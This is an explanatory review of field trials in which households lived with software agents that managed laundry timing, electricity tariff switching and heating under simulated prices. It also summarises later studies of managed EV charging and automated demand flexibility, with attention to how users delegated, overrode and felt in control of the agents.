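# Joel Fischer's field studies of autonomous energy agents and home tariff switching

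## The researchers, the problem and how the trials were set up

Joel Fischer is a professor at the University of Nottingham who works on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Between 2014 and 2016 he and colleagues at Nottingham and the University of Southampton published three trials in which people lived with an energy agent at home. An agent here means software that monitors data and acts or advises on a user's behalf. Ten people spent a month with Agent B, which helped them book their laundry for cheaper hours and charged a simulated battery around the bookings. Tariff Agent, which suggested or made daily changes of electricity tariff, went to ten people for two weeks and then, in a revised version, to another twelve for six weeks. (A tariff, in the British sense, is a pricing scheme for electricity and has nothing to do with imports.)

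In all the trials, the researchers studied whether people would let software make decisions that cost them money, and on what terms. Engineers already had plenty of algorithms for managing household electricity, but Alan (2016) points out in *People's Interaction with Future Autonomous Energy Systems* that they lacked studies of people living with one.

### The team and its funding

Fischer co-authored the papers on all three trials but was not first author on any of them. Enrico Costanza of Southampton is first author of the Agent B paper. The two tariff trials were part of Alper Alan's doctoral work at Southampton, which Costanza and Sarvapali Ramchurn supervised. *Tariff Agent* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2016) reports both in full. Tom Rodden of Nottingham and Nicholas Jennings of Southampton also worked on all three trials.

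According to his biography at the University of Nottingham, Fischer took his doctorate there in 2011 with a thesis on when mobile phone users are receptive to interruptions. This was useful preparation for studying software that texts people about their electricity. He still belongs to Nottingham's Mixed Reality Lab and has a senior research role in Responsible AI UK, a five-year programme led by Southampton. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* puts the government's investment in the programme at £31 million. Responsible AI UK lists Ramchurn as its chief executive, so his partnership with Fischer has continued beyond the energy work.

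ORCHID partly funded the tariff trials, and a Turkish government scholarship supported Alan. ORCHID studied what its leaders called human-agent collectives, groups in which people and software agents work together and control can pass between them. It ran from January 2011 to June 2016 and joined Southampton, Oxford and Nottingham with industrial partners. According to the grant record, UKRI's *Human-Agent Collectives*, its two areas of application were future energy networks and disaster response. Lowry (2015) put the budget at £10 million, half of it from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and the staff at around 60 researchers.

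### Tariffs and the case for an agent

A simple electricity tariff combines a unit rate, which is the price of each kilowatt-hour, with a standing charge, which is a fixed daily fee. In an invented example, one tariff costs 20p a day plus 15p per kilowatt-hour and another costs 60p a day plus 10p per kilowatt-hour. If a household uses *x* kilowatt-hours in a day, the bills are 20 + 15*x* and 60 + 10*x* pence, which are equal at *x* = 8. The first tariff is cheaper if the household uses less than 8 kilowatt-hours and the second is cheaper if it uses more, so choosing the cheaper tariff depends on forecasting the household's use.

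Real tariffs could be much harder to compare. *AgentSwitch* (Ramchurn, Osborne and colleagues, 2013) describes tariffs that charge 20p per kilowatt-hour for a first block of consumption and 5p beyond it, or 5p between 11pm and 7am, with temporary discounts on top. The paper also reports that 40 to 60 per cent of British consumers stayed with the same supplier year after year.

Two developments were likely to make the choice harder still. Smart meters typically record consumption every half hour, which lets suppliers charge different prices at different times. Suppliers also had a growing reason to do so, because wind and solar output depends on the weather, while demand is concentrated in short peaks that are expensive to meet. A price that rises when electricity is scarce gives people a reason to run the washing machine later, but it also means somebody has to watch the price.

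Alan thinks this is a job for software, since most people have little interest in energy. The British figures on people who never switch are better evidence of this than the finding he cites, that Americans spend only two hours a year searching for better energy deals. *Recommending Energy Tariffs and Load Shifting Based on Smart Household Usage Profiling*, a 2013 conference paper by Fischer, Ramchurn and colleagues, makes much the same claim. Alan and the paper both rely on a US Department of Energy introduction to the smart grid, but the passage the paper quotes is a prediction of what consumers will be willing to do, with no measurement behind it.

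Switching was also slow. Alan and colleagues give an average of around 17 days, taken from a price comparison site. MoneySavingExpert (2016) treated 17 days as the time the quicker suppliers took. Licences then allowed five weeks, and the industry had just pledged to complete switches in 21 days. The limit is now five working days, which Ofgem (2023), the energy regulator, traces to a licence change of July 2022. Under Ofgem's *Supplier Guaranteed Standard of Performance*, suppliers that miss the limit have owed the household £30 since April 2024. Energy UK's *Energy Switch Guarantee members' compliance with key commitments* (2026) shows that suppliers signed up to the industry's voluntary guarantee completed 99.66 per cent of switches on time between July and September 2025. At 17 days per switch, a household switching continuously would have made about 21 switches a year. Tariff Agent's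 users could switch every day, which is still not possible in practice.

### Who decides when control changes hands

The debate over delegating tasks to software agents predates smart meters. Alan recounts a 1997 debate in which Ben Shneiderman argued that people can take responsibility for what happens only if their systems are predictable and fully under their control. Pattie Maes replied that this approach was becoming inadequate for computer environments and that untrained users would have to delegate some tasks, provided they could bypass the agent when they wanted to.

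Much of the research that followed was on adjustable autonomy, in which the agent varies its own independence. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) explains why it is difficult for an agent to work out whether and when to hand over a decision. The user often knows better than the agent, but interruptions are disruptive and the user may never answer. Earlier systems made this choice once, using a rule such as handing over the decision if uncertainty was high or a mistake could do serious harm. Scerri and colleagues used a planned sequence of steps instead. An agent might try to settle a matter alone, then postpone a meeting to allow more time, and only then ask its user and wait. Their agents rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California for over six months. Some users wanted a guarantee that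 particular decisions would come to them, so the researchers added constraints that allowed it.

Alan and colleagues use "flexible autonomy" to mean a design in which the user can, at any time, change how much the agent does unasked or give it information. Users could move between Tariff Agent's settings, which ranged from texting them a suggestion to switching tariffs without telling them.

ORCHID's own leaders used the phrase more loosely. In *On Human-Agent Collectives*, Jennings, Moreau and colleagues apply it to agents that sometimes act entirely alone and sometimes under close human guidance, and they leave open when software should override a person. The drawback of the narrower sense used in the tariff trials is that the agent need not ask for help, so the user has to notice when help is needed. Alan and colleagues accept that the user must therefore be able to see what the agent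 is doing.

### What people said before they had an agent

Two studies from 2013 led up to the trials. In one, a Nottingham team that included Rodden and Fischer ran four focus groups with 17 people aged 25 to 77, all of whom regularly dealt with their household's energy bill. Because the future electricity system did not exist yet, the team presented it in a whiteboard animation, in which a hand sketched while a narrator talked. The animation had three parts, covering the present system, the near future, and a later future in which agents managed electricity in the home. Participants discussed what they had seen between the parts, and also watched demonstrations of a price comparison site and a tariff recommender.

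Most participants had little interest in managing their energy, though they felt they ought to have more. Their first reaction to an agent was hostile. One participant expected to break any machine that gave instructions about when to do the washing, and others suspected that higher peak prices were just a way for energy companies to earn more. Participants could imagine an agent as an advocate against those companies, provided that they kept the final choice and could inspect its reasons. Their views also depended on who owned the agent and whom it worked for. The team had shown different groups different versions of the far future, and Alan and colleagues report that people were much more critical when the supplier installed and owned the system than when the householder did. On privacy, participants were less bothered by the monitoring itself than by what a company might sell or advertise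 based on it.

The team drew four design principles from these sessions:

- Tell users who owns the agent, what it is for and what it may do.
- Keep the infrastructure open, so that people can get at their own energy data and replace an agent they distrust.
- Build in an account of each action that an ordinary user can follow, including what triggered it. The team conceded that this is hard when the agent works from machine learning and probabilities.
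- Treat consent as a continuing matter, with a right to withdraw, because a single approval at the start does not fit a system that monitors people all the time.

These were opinions about a cartoon, and they show people's first worries. The other 2013 study came closer to real decisions because it used people's own electricity data. AgentSwitch was a web service that recommended tariffs based on a household's recorded consumption, so nobody had to guess a yearly total. To estimate that total, it took the national pattern of use over the year, scaled it to the home, adjusted it to the home's own readings and daily rhythm, and added up the resulting curve, a technique called Bayesian quadrature. In a test on 18 homes, Ramchurn and colleagues found a typical error of 0.27 megawatt-hours, compared with 0.28 for simply assuming that each home would continue at its average rate so far. The technique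 improved the estimate very little in that test, though they hoped for a larger improvement with data covering a full year.

Fischer led the user study. Ten people, half of them university colleagues from outside the project, tried the service with three months of their own readings and then gave interviews. Fischer and colleagues report that the service found cheaper tariffs for nine of them, with estimated savings of £35 to £391 a year and a mean of £132. Enthusiasm was limited, and everyone thought switching was a nuisance. One person did not want an unfamiliar supplier, another objected on moral grounds to the recommended company's selling techniques and was already paying extra for a greener tariff, and a third liked their current supplier's website. People also worried about exit penalties, and two had earlier turned down savings of about £60 a year as not worth the trouble.

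One of those two said that if a system did the switching, and did it well, a saving of £50 or even £10 would be worth having, since automation would make switching less of a nuisance. Another participant was "quite happy for an agent to change my tariff", but then asked for a spending limit, notice of each switch and a chance to approve it, which is closer to taking advice than to delegating. A third participant rejected the idea because the savings figures on the screen looked wrong. These comments came from a session of about 45 minutes in which no agent switched anything, so they could not show what the same people would do after a week of good or bad decisions.

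### Real electricity, invented prices

The home trials tried to supply that experience. All three used the same basic method. A sensor measured the electricity that the household really used, and the researchers' software priced it under an invented scheme. Each participant started with a sum of money, the budget; the software deducted the simulated cost of energy as the trial went on, and the participant kept the remainder. This is the budget reward:

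payment = starting budget − total simulated energy cost

In another illustrative example, a household that used 8 kilowatt-hours in a day at a simulated rate of 20p, when it could have had 15p, would lose 40p from its final payment. Alan and colleagues paid participants in shopping vouchers. They trace the idea of rewards that mimic energy prices to a 1981 experiment in blocks of flats with a shared electricity meter. Logs recorded how people used the software, such as which pages they opened and which settings they changed. The researchers then asked them why in exit interviews, which lasted 20 to 30 minutes in the tariff trials.

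The method has some important strengths. The washing, cooking and unexpected guests were real, and they upset the agent's forecasts as they would any forecast. People dealt with the agent during their ordinary lives, when they were busy, away or had forgotten about it, and its mistakes caused them measurable losses.

The agent's tariff choices did not change anyone's actual bill. Participants kept paying their own suppliers at their own rates, so a household with a cheap night rate could have had a real incentive to use electricity at one time and a simulated incentive to use it at another. The researchers provided the money at stake, so a bad decision reduced a payment from them, not the household's own savings. People may well be more relaxed about that than about a direct debit. The tariff trials also removed most of what the AgentSwitch participants had complained about. Switching took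 a click or a text message, there was no exit fee or welcome pack, and a university ran the agent, so the question of which company was behind it hardly came up in use. Participants' willingness to delegate under those conditions is probably near the upper end of what a commercial service could expect.

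## A washing machine agent in ten households

Agent B handled only the washing machine, in an imagined future where the price of electricity changed every 15 minutes. In *Doing the Laundry with Agents*, Costanza, Fischer and colleagues (2014) cite earlier research on people living in experimental smart homes on a campus. Those residents could move a wash more easily than cooking or entertainment, but checking prices disrupted their routines. When those researchers later automated the job, the residents did not trust the automation and overrode it every time. With Agent B, by contrast, users decided when to wash and the agent decided when to buy the electricity.

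### How Agent B worked

To do a wash, a user opened a website and chose a programme. Agent B displayed a calendar of the next seven days, with a predicted price for that wash at every possible time, coloured from green for cheap to red for expensive. The user then booked a slot. An optional display showed the prices without the agent and battery, so that users could see what they were gaining.

The agent predicted electricity prices from weather forecasts and expected national demand. The researchers invented a pricing rule in which the price rose with demand, fell with wind power and never went below zero. But the wind and demand data were real, so the forecasts were realistically uncertain. Every 15 minutes the agent updated its forecast, rechecked the bookings and decided whether to charge the household's simulated battery. If it had filled the battery during a windy night, the morning's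 wash cost roughly the night's price, even if electricity had since become more expensive.

Agent B sent a reminder ten minutes before each slot. It also sent an alert if the predicted price of a booked wash rose by more than a set amount (50p by default), and suggested the nearest cheaper time. Some of the text alerts let the user accept the new time by replying "GO". The user still had to load the machine and switch it on.

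### What the agent gained from a booking

The simulated battery held 1 kilowatt-hour, enough for between one and a half and three washes, and took about 40 minutes to fill. It also leaked 2 watts, since real batteries slowly lose their charge. Charging it a day early therefore wasted

2 watts × 24 hours = 48 watt-hours

or about 5 per cent of a full charge. Buying a day early made sense only if electricity was at least 5 per cent cheaper then, so the agent needed to know when the wash would happen.

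If users had told the agent nothing and it had kept the battery full, it would have had to replace up to 336 watt-hours of leakage a week. A household doing three washes a week would have used between 1 and 2 kilowatt-hours on them, so the leak would have added between 17 and 34 per cent. That is a real cost, but the agent could have done much of the topping up when electricity was cheap or even free. The researchers wanted a battery that users would find credible and did not try to model a real one accurately, so these figures apply only to their scenario.

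### Bookings and washes

Ten households lived with Agent B for at least a month. Each participant had a starting budget of £50 and received another £30 for their time. The researchers defined the trial as 15 hours of washing machine use instead of a fixed number of days, to be fair to people with different amounts of laundry.

Participants made 155 bookings, on average 26 hours ahead. A few very early bookings probably raised that average, because most people booked 18 hours ahead or less. Participants booked 77 per cent of their washes and did the other 26 without booking. That makes about 113 washes, about 87 of them booked, so nearly 70 bookings seem not to have led to a separate wash. Many of these were probably spare slots, since people who booked far ahead often reserved several in a row to keep their timing flexible. Half the participants always washed within about half an hour of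 the time they had booked, while others were occasionally off by several hours.

Washes involved much more money in the trial than they would on a real bill. A wash used between a third and two thirds of a kilowatt-hour, which would cost 7p to 13p at 20p per kilowatt-hour, but the default alert went off only when the price rose by 50p. The researchers had scaled the invented prices to suit the budget. This made the prices noticeable over a short trial, but it also made people's willingness to rearrange their laundry weak evidence of what they would do to save a few pence.

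### Whose routines could absorb it

Some people found booking easy. Laura was a teacher whose partner, a sports instructor, could go through three outfits in a day. She already planned the washing to keep it from piling up, and she called the system "just like an extension of" that planning. Oscar, a student, had not planned his washing before. He used to discover the night before that he had no clean clothes, wash some, and wear them slightly damp. With Agent B he washed in the mornings, which left time for things to dry, and he thought this was an improvement.

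Carl worked from home four days a week and normally did a wash whenever he had time and the sun was out. He could not predict when he would have a full load, and felt that he would have to plan his washing around his routine instead of getting on with it. Jane, a caterer who did the laundry for a family of three, had the same difficulty but went to great lengths to comply. She sometimes left the washing undone because the price was high. One fine day she wanted to wash some curtains and dry them outside, but she waited for a cheaper slot without knowing whether the weather would hold.

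Jane also ran smaller loads. Before the trial she let the basket fill up and then split it in two, but now she washed what she had when she had a slot. Costanza and colleagues ask whether small loads are sustainable even at off-peak times. Moving washes may also have led Jane to use her tumble dryer more. She had said in her first interview that good weather saved her from using it, so a wash she moved from a dry day to a cheap one could have ended up in the dryer. The trial measured only the washing machine. The agent used the weather forecast to estimate wind power, but not to predict whether clothes would dry.

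### The charging nobody noticed and the offer nobody took

Agent B made decisions about the battery every 15 minutes and spent the participants' money carrying them out. Nobody seems to have minded, and most people hardly noticed. The agent needed the laundry bookings to plan its charging, but participants thought the bookings were there to keep them to a schedule, and described the system as a tool for organising their laundry.

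No participant ever accepted the agent's offer to rebook, although it had already found a cheaper time and accepting took a one-word text. Some responded to an alert by going to the calendar and moving the wash themselves. Oscar said he wanted to see for himself which slot was cheaper, but he thought he would have started leaving it to the planner in a longer trial.

People seem more willing to delegate a decision about electricity than one about their day. The battery could charge at 3am without affecting anybody, while a new washing slot required someone to be at home with a full load and time to hang it up. Agent B had information about prices but almost none about these other conditions. In the first tariff trial, people accepted suggestions by text, and a new tariff did not require anyone to be at home.

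This evidence is uncertain for two reasons. First, the paper does not report how many offers the agent sent. The number may have been small, since only some alerts included an offer and most people left the threshold at 50p. Second, it is doubtful that people delegated the charging if they did not know about it. Their lack of complaint is as consistent with never having thought about the charging as it is with trust, and they had no occasion to find out that Agent B had charged badly.

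### Utility against convenience

Costanza and colleagues interpret these findings as a trade-off between convenience and utility, meaning financial savings and an efficient grid. At one end of the spectrum, users declare exactly when they will use electricity, which helps the system plan well but requires users to plan ahead. At the other end, an agent learns people's habits and predicts what they will do, as the Nest thermostat does. This spares them the work, but wrong predictions waste energy, and people lose trust in a system they cannot question.

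The trade-off fits Carl well but Oscar badly, since Oscar got both cheaper washing and a better routine. Jane may have lost on both counts, because she had more work and possibly used more electricity. The authors point out that an exact booking loses its value if the user cannot keep to it. They did not report how much money the agent saved anyone, so the trial measured the inconvenience (in interviews) but not the utility that was supposed to make up for it.

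Much seems to depend on what the system asks the user to declare. The authors recommend time frames instead of rigid slots, which would have helped Carl. Electric cars suit this approach particularly well because a driver can give a departure time and let the software choose when to charge.

### Overrides and load shifting in recent trials

Unlike Agent B, software for a car or a heat pump can also operate the appliance itself. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports a trial in Alberta that randomly assigned 202 electric cars to three groups. For 70 of the cars, software scheduled charging to avoid overloading the local transformer, while ensuring that each car was ready by its departure time. Owners could override the schedule by pressing "Charge Now", but they then lost that day's reward. They pressed it in 44 of 5,743 managed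 charges, or 0.8 per cent.

However, 20 of those 70 cars left the trial, compared with 9 of the 70 whose owners only received a reward for charging off-peak. Nine of the 20 dropped out after a password fault between the app and Tesla's systems, and without them the two groups left at similar rates. Bailey and colleagues accept that happier users might have bothered to reconnect. Override rates can always understate dislike of the automation, because people who strongly dislike it can leave instead of overriding it.

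A home heating trial is a closer parallel to Agent B's unnoticed charging. The energy supplier OVO and the innovation charity Nesta remotely controlled the heat pumps in 58 homes, warming the homes by an extra 1°C beforehand and letting them run 1°C cooler than usual between 4pm and 7pm. According to Nesta's *The future of heat*, this moved about 30 per cent of heating demand out of the peak. OVO's *‘Set and forget’ eases grid strain and keeps consumers cosy, study shows* reports that 60 per cent of participants did not notice, and that only 1 per cent of users overrode the system in January. OVO has an interest in selling the service, and 58 homes is a small sample, but the pattern matches the one in Alberta.

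All these people had volunteered. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, tested how many people would sign up for managed charging. They worked with a Californian electricity provider to offer it to more than 5,000 households with electric cars, at randomly chosen levels of payment. With no monthly payment, 1.0 per cent enrolled. At $40 a month, about 15 per cent of a typical electricity bill, 4.6 per cent did. About a fifth of those who enrolled never let the software manage a charge, but they were still paid.

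The two car trials also had different defaults. In Alberta the software took over unless the owner stopped it, whereas the Californian drivers had to activate it. Agent B had both kinds of feature. People went along with its automatic charging but ignored its offer, which needed a reply. The default may therefore explain part of the contrast in the laundry trial, alongside the disruption a new slot would have caused.

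The largest body of evidence on whether automation shifts more electricity than people do by hand comes from CrowdFlex, a set of trials led by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO). Some of the trials notified households and paid them to change their use for an hour or two. NESO's *CrowdFlex* (2025) reports that about 107,000 OVO customers in these trials cut their electricity use by 1 to 5 per cent when asked to use less, and raised it by 8 to 20 per cent when asked to use more. Text messages with reminders and notifications added 3 to 4 percentage points to the increases. In NESO's surveys, the difficulty people mentioned most was remembering to take part.

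In the parallel car-charging trials, NESO found that automatic control alone cut demand from chargers by 24 per cent among OVO's customers and 48 per cent among those of Ohme, a charging company. These figures are percentages of the charger's demand, not the whole household's, so they cannot be compared directly with the 1 to 5 per cent. NESO's *CrowdFlex Closure Report* (2026) puts the overall gain in flexibility from automation at about 30 per cent.

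Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Charge*, do give a figure for whole households. A British tariff that controlled car charging cut their peak demand by 42 per cent, and more than half of them never overrode it, according to Evison (2025) in *AI-managed EV charging ‘could save £650’ on bills*. Part of the difference from CrowdFlex must come from the car, a large load that can wait until the small hours. Metcalfe is also chief economist of the institute behind the trial. The Octopus Energy Group, which offered the tariff, founded that institute, according to Centre for Net Zero's *Forecasting the future of energy demand* (2025).

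The Alberta trial compared the two approaches directly. The people who responded to prices shifted more, increasing their off-peak charging by 54 per cent, while the managed group's timing barely changed on average. (Many cars can follow a schedule set by the owner, so this was not all manual effort.) But the managed group's software was designed to prevent overloads, and it did that better. The price group all started charging when the cheap period began, which more than doubled the overloading of simulated local transformers in off-peak hours. Managed charging reduced evening overloads by about two thirds without creating a new peak at night.

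## The first tariff-switching trial: ten people for two weeks

The whole task in the first tariff trial was a spending decision. Ten people in Southampton, half of them members of the university, used Tariff Agent for 14 days with a starting budget of £30 each. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and friends of those contacts, and none had used an energy monitor before. *A Field Study of Human-Agent Interaction for Electricity Tariff Switching* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2014) first reported the trial, and the 2016 paper on both tariff trials reanalysed the interviews.

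### Four tariffs and the wind

Each day, participants could choose the next day's tariff from a list of four. One charged a fixed 15p per kilowatt-hour. The other three came from imaginary suppliers that bought wind power a day ahead and paid more to make up any shortfall. These suppliers charged a low rate for the electricity that wind covered and a high rate for the rest: 3p and 23p on tariff A, 8p and 18p on B, and 10p and 16p on C. If a household uses *c* kilowatt-hours on a day when *w* kilowatt-hours of wind power are available to it, a wind tariff costs

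cost = low rate × min(*c*, *w*) + high rate × max(0, *c* − *w*)

The best choice depends only on the share of the household's use that wind covers. If that share is *s*, the average price per kilowatt-hour is 23 − 20*s* pence on A, 18 − 10*s* on B and 16 − 6*s* on C.

| Share of use covered by wind | Fixed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15p | 23p | 18p | 16p |
| One sixth | 15p | 19.7p | 16.3p | 15p |
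| One half | 15p | 13p | 13p | 13p |
| All | 15p | 3p | 8p | 10p |

The fixed tariff is cheapest when wind covers less than a sixth of the household's use, because 16 − 6*s* is then above 15. C is cheapest between one sixth and one half, and A is cheapest above one half, where 23 − 20*s* falls below 16 − 6*s*. B ties with A and C at exactly one half, and at every other share one of them is cheaper than B. The researchers offered three wind tariffs to make the choice harder, which they hoped would encourage people to consider delegating it.

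A wrong forecast could be expensive. Suppose a household will use 10 kilowatt-hours, with 6 forecast to come from wind. Tariff A should then cost 6 × 3p + 4 × 23p = £1.10, against £1.50 on the fixed tariff. If the wind supplies only 3, tariff A costs 3 × 3p + 7 × 23p = £1.70, while tariff C would have cost £1.42.

C was fairly low-risk. With no wind it cost only 1p per kilowatt-hour more than the fixed tariff, and with plenty of wind it cost 5p less. Participants spent an average of £13.45 over the trial, which suggests that they used 6 or 7 kilowatt-hours a day. At that rate, two windless weeks on C would have cost about £1 more than the fixed tariff. The agent chose whichever tariff had the lowest predicted cost, however uncertain the prediction, and users could not tell it to avoid risk.

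### Forecasting tomorrow from yesterday

The researchers took the wind figures from 28 days of real forecasts and measurements in parts of Britain with wind turbines. They scaled these to each household's average use, so that wind would cover all the demand on some days and not on others. They wanted the agent to make mistakes, to see how people would react. They recognised that the scaling would keep the savings small, which might make it hard for users to see any benefit from the agent.

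The forecast of household use was very simple. On day *d* the agent had to choose a tariff for day *d* + 1, and the last complete day of readings was day *d* − 1, so it used that day's total:

forecast use on day *d* + 1 = actual use on day *d* − 1

The agent therefore used Thursday's use as its forecast for Saturday, and Saturday's as its forecast for Monday. Alan and colleagues chose this rule partly because earlier research had found that sophisticated machine learning also predicted daily use poorly, and partly because they wanted users to be able to follow the agent's reasoning.

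Users could correct the forecast on the website. When they selected a different level of use, the estimated cost of each tariff changed immediately, and they could save the new figure for the agent to use. Maria, a computer scientist, made two corrections that the agent's own rule would have missed. She lowered the forecast for a weekend away, and on a Friday she raised it for the next day because she stayed at home on Saturdays and did the washing.

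Ender, a law student, avoided the riskier tariffs when he planned to wash clothes. This made sense because extra use reduces the share that wind can cover. With 5 kilowatt-hours of wind, A is the best tariff for a household using up to 10 kilowatt-hours, but C is better above that. Alisa, a lawyer who lived with four other adults, found forecasting much harder. One day her flatmates had what she called a "party of washing machine use", running several loads of laundry that she had no way of knowing about in advance.

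### Three settings and a daily report

Users could choose between three settings:

- Suggestion-only: if the tariff for the next day did not look like the cheapest, the agent texted a suggestion and switched only if the user replied "Yes".
- Semi-autonomous: the agent switched without asking, then texted the user to say so.
- Fully autonomous: the agent switched without asking and sent no text about the switch.

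Everyone started on the suggestion-only setting. On every setting, the agent also texted a daily report of the previous day's tariff, use and cost, and how much the user had saved or lost. It sent users on a wind tariff a warning if their forecast use exceeded 80 per cent of the forecast wind supply.

The savings in these reports made the agent look better than it was. Alan explains that if the user had been on the cheapest tariff, the report gave the saving compared with the most expensive one. If the user had been on any other tariff, it gave the loss compared with the cheapest. In the example above, if the wind had supplied the expected 6 kilowatt-hours, the report would have shown a saving of 40p for tariff A, even though B would have cost only 10p more. Participants often said they used these texts to track their budgets, so the generous comparison may have improved their opinion of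 the agent.

### What the participants did

Nobody chose the fully autonomous setting, but five of the ten moved to the semi-autonomous one. Together they used it for 29 of the whole group's 140 days of use. One person accounted for 14 of those days, so the other four averaged less than four days each. Two of the five later moved back to suggestion-only.

The agent sent 15 suggestions, and users accepted 10, which the papers report as 66 per cent. Two people received no suggestions because they were already on the best tariff. Ender learned to take the agent's suggestions more seriously after he ignored one to choose the fixed tariff and lost money.

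Three others never accepted a suggestion and stayed on the fixed tariff. Alan and colleagues put this down mainly to risk, because some participants knew they might save money on a wind tariff but did not want their costs to depend on the weather. However, these three received at most five suggestions between them, since only five texts in the whole trial went without a "Yes". The agent was supposed to text users on any day when their tariff did not look like the cheapest. If it worked as described, it must have estimated that the fixed tariff was cheapest for these three on at least 37 of their combined 42 days.

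Other participants preferred the wind tariffs because they seemed better for the environment. The 2016 paper reports that this led some of them to ignore suggestions and stay on a tariff that was not always the cheapest. An agent that considers only predicted cost poorly represents someone who cares about wind power or dislikes risk, so that person could have good reason not to delegate to it even if they trusted its arithmetic completely.

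Participants corrected the forecast of their own use 26 times. The 2014 paper states that all five people who used the semi-autonomous setting did this, but its count for each participant shows that one of them, a human resources manager called Greta, made no corrections. The other four made 21, including 18 by Ender and Ivan. Claudia and Alisa, who never changed their setting, made the remaining five. The count still supports the claim that some people both delegated and gave the agent information.

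### Delegating and feeling in control

People who let the agent switch for them still talked as if they were in charge. Louisa, a manager with a child, chose the semi-autonomous setting because she was busy and did not want another task. She liked the confirmation texts because, she said, "this way I know and I feel in control actually". Explaining how the system saved her money, she said "I can change the tariff and I can predict for next day", although the agent was doing most of the switching. Maria also left the switching to the agent, and its texts reminded her to check whether she was about to have an unusual day.

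Alan and colleagues conclude that people can use an autonomous system and stay in control. Maria's case supports this well. She left the daily calculation to the agent and gave it information that an electricity meter could not provide, such as when she would be away. Louisa's case supports it less. She picked one tariff by hand and corrected one forecast in two weeks, so her feeling of control came mostly from receiving texts and knowing she could step in. That may have been reasonable, since she said her use hardly changed from day to day, but her feeling of control is poor evidence of how closely she was supervising the agent.

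Some people could not have supervised the agent very well. Claudia understood that it compared one day's use with another's, but not that the wind mattered too. She was puzzled when it suggested switching even though her use had barely changed.

### Three guidelines and the evidence for them

Alan and colleagues drew three guidelines from the trial in 2014:

- Give users an easy way to receive updates on what the agent is doing.
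- Let users tell the agent about their plans, and have the agent act on them.
- Let users adjust the agent's autonomy, so that they can hand over control or take it back.

The paper argues that users do not reduce the agent's autonomy by giving it information. Maria's corrections gave the agent a better forecast, but the agent still chose the tariff.

The 2014 paper supports the first guideline partly by noting that nobody disabled the text messages, but this is weak evidence because, according to the 2016 paper, users could not switch off the daily reports or make them less frequent. The interviews are better evidence, because nobody described the texts as intrusive, though Greta thought she would eventually prefer them weekly. Participants also chose to look at the page listing the agent's past forecasts and choices, which accounted for 43 per cent of their page views.

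Nobody chose the fully autonomous setting, which differed from the one below it only in that the agent didn't text the user about each switch. The agent made the same decisions on both settings, so avoiding the top one showed that people wanted to be told about switches, not that they wanted to decide on them. Greta's reason was that "if something changes I would like to know about it". The text also had some practical value, because it arrived before the new tariff took effect and gave the user time to object, while the daily report would have revealed the switch only afterwards. Giving up the text would only have spared users one message, so it would have been surprising if many had done it.

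The researchers made suggestion-only the default because it required the most from users, and they wanted to see whether people would move to a less demanding setting. The five who moved did so deliberately, but it is harder to know what the other five wanted. Claudia and Alisa often picked tariffs or corrected forecasts themselves, so they were clearly using their control. Mehmet and Sinha did neither, and Omar picked a tariff once. These three may have liked to approve each switch, or they may never have thought about the setting. If half the participants had started on the semi-autonomous setting, the researchers could have separated a preference for control from a tendency to keep the default.

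Participants who moved back to suggestion-only seem to have been taking over for a day rather than giving up on the agent. According to the 2016 paper, users on either of the higher settings had to return to suggestion-only to pick a tariff by hand. The recorded actions fit this explanation. Ender, Maria and Ivan changed their settings four or five times each, and each picked between three and five tariffs by hand. Louisa and Greta changed their settings once, and picked one tariff between them. If all these changes were between the lower two settings, Ender, Maria and Ivan each went back twice, which would make three people who moved back, although the 2014 paper reports two.

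### An agent that controlled the heating

*It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) tested an agent whose mistakes could make people uncomfortable, whereas a mistake by Tariff Agent only cost them part of a payment. Costanza and Ramchurn also worked on this trial, but Fischer did not. For four weeks in February and March 2015, 30 British households used an experimental thermostat that adjusted their real heating as a simulated energy price changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p. Each household started with a budget of £100.

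The researchers compared three designs, with ten households using each. In the manual design, users set sliders to choose a temperature for each of four price levels. The other two designs learned these preferences from the temperatures users requested. With "direct learning", the thermostat treated each button press as evidence of what the user liked, so it could take several presses to change the temperature by half a degree. With "indirect learning", the thermostat went to the requested temperature for an hour and then returned to the one it had learned.

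Alan and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs in how people used them, how much they responded to prices or how much they saved. Households with indirect learning spent £30 on average, compared with £55 in each of the other groups. But homes differ so much in insulation and routine that ten per group is too few to tell why spending differed, or to show that the designs worked equally well.

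The researchers interviewed 26 of the households. All of them were happy for the thermostat to respond to prices by itself, and they generally felt in control, though one man said it had to be "very straightforward for me to override". Many users did override it, using a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the thermostat had learned. This suggests that people can feel in control without a text about every change. In this trial they could see the current temperature and price on a tablet and step in if they disagreed.

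Two participants complained about the learning. One came home to a house that was far too warm, and the other wanted the thermostat to "let me decide more". It had learned how they responded to prices, but it had no information about whether they were out or in bed. Both had the direct-learning design, in which the algorithm treated a request for a new temperature only as a suggestion. But people with that design tended to understand the learning better. Users of the indirect design were more likely to think, wrongly, that the thermostat was learning the times of day at which they changed the temperature. The indirect design did what users asked straight away, which may have made the learning harder to see.

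### The level of autonomy people ask for

Participants in a more recent study also started out cautious. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in Britain to build personal agents that could express their views on household energy. The agents used a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. At first, all 12 people preferred an essentially suggestion-only agent, which would give advice and act only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence as it earned their trust. One participant, who could not make sense of energy tariffs, was already happy to let AI find the best one.

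Drivers have similar preferences, according to *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), a survey of 126 people, mostly in Germany, about software agents in cars. For most functions, the average answer fell between letting the agent make suggestions and letting it act with the driver's approval, but individual answers varied widely. Both studies recorded what people said they wanted. In the tariff trial, half the participants let the agent do more than make suggestions within two weeks. Stated preferences may therefore underestimate how much people will delegate once they have tried it, although the stakes in that trial were very low.

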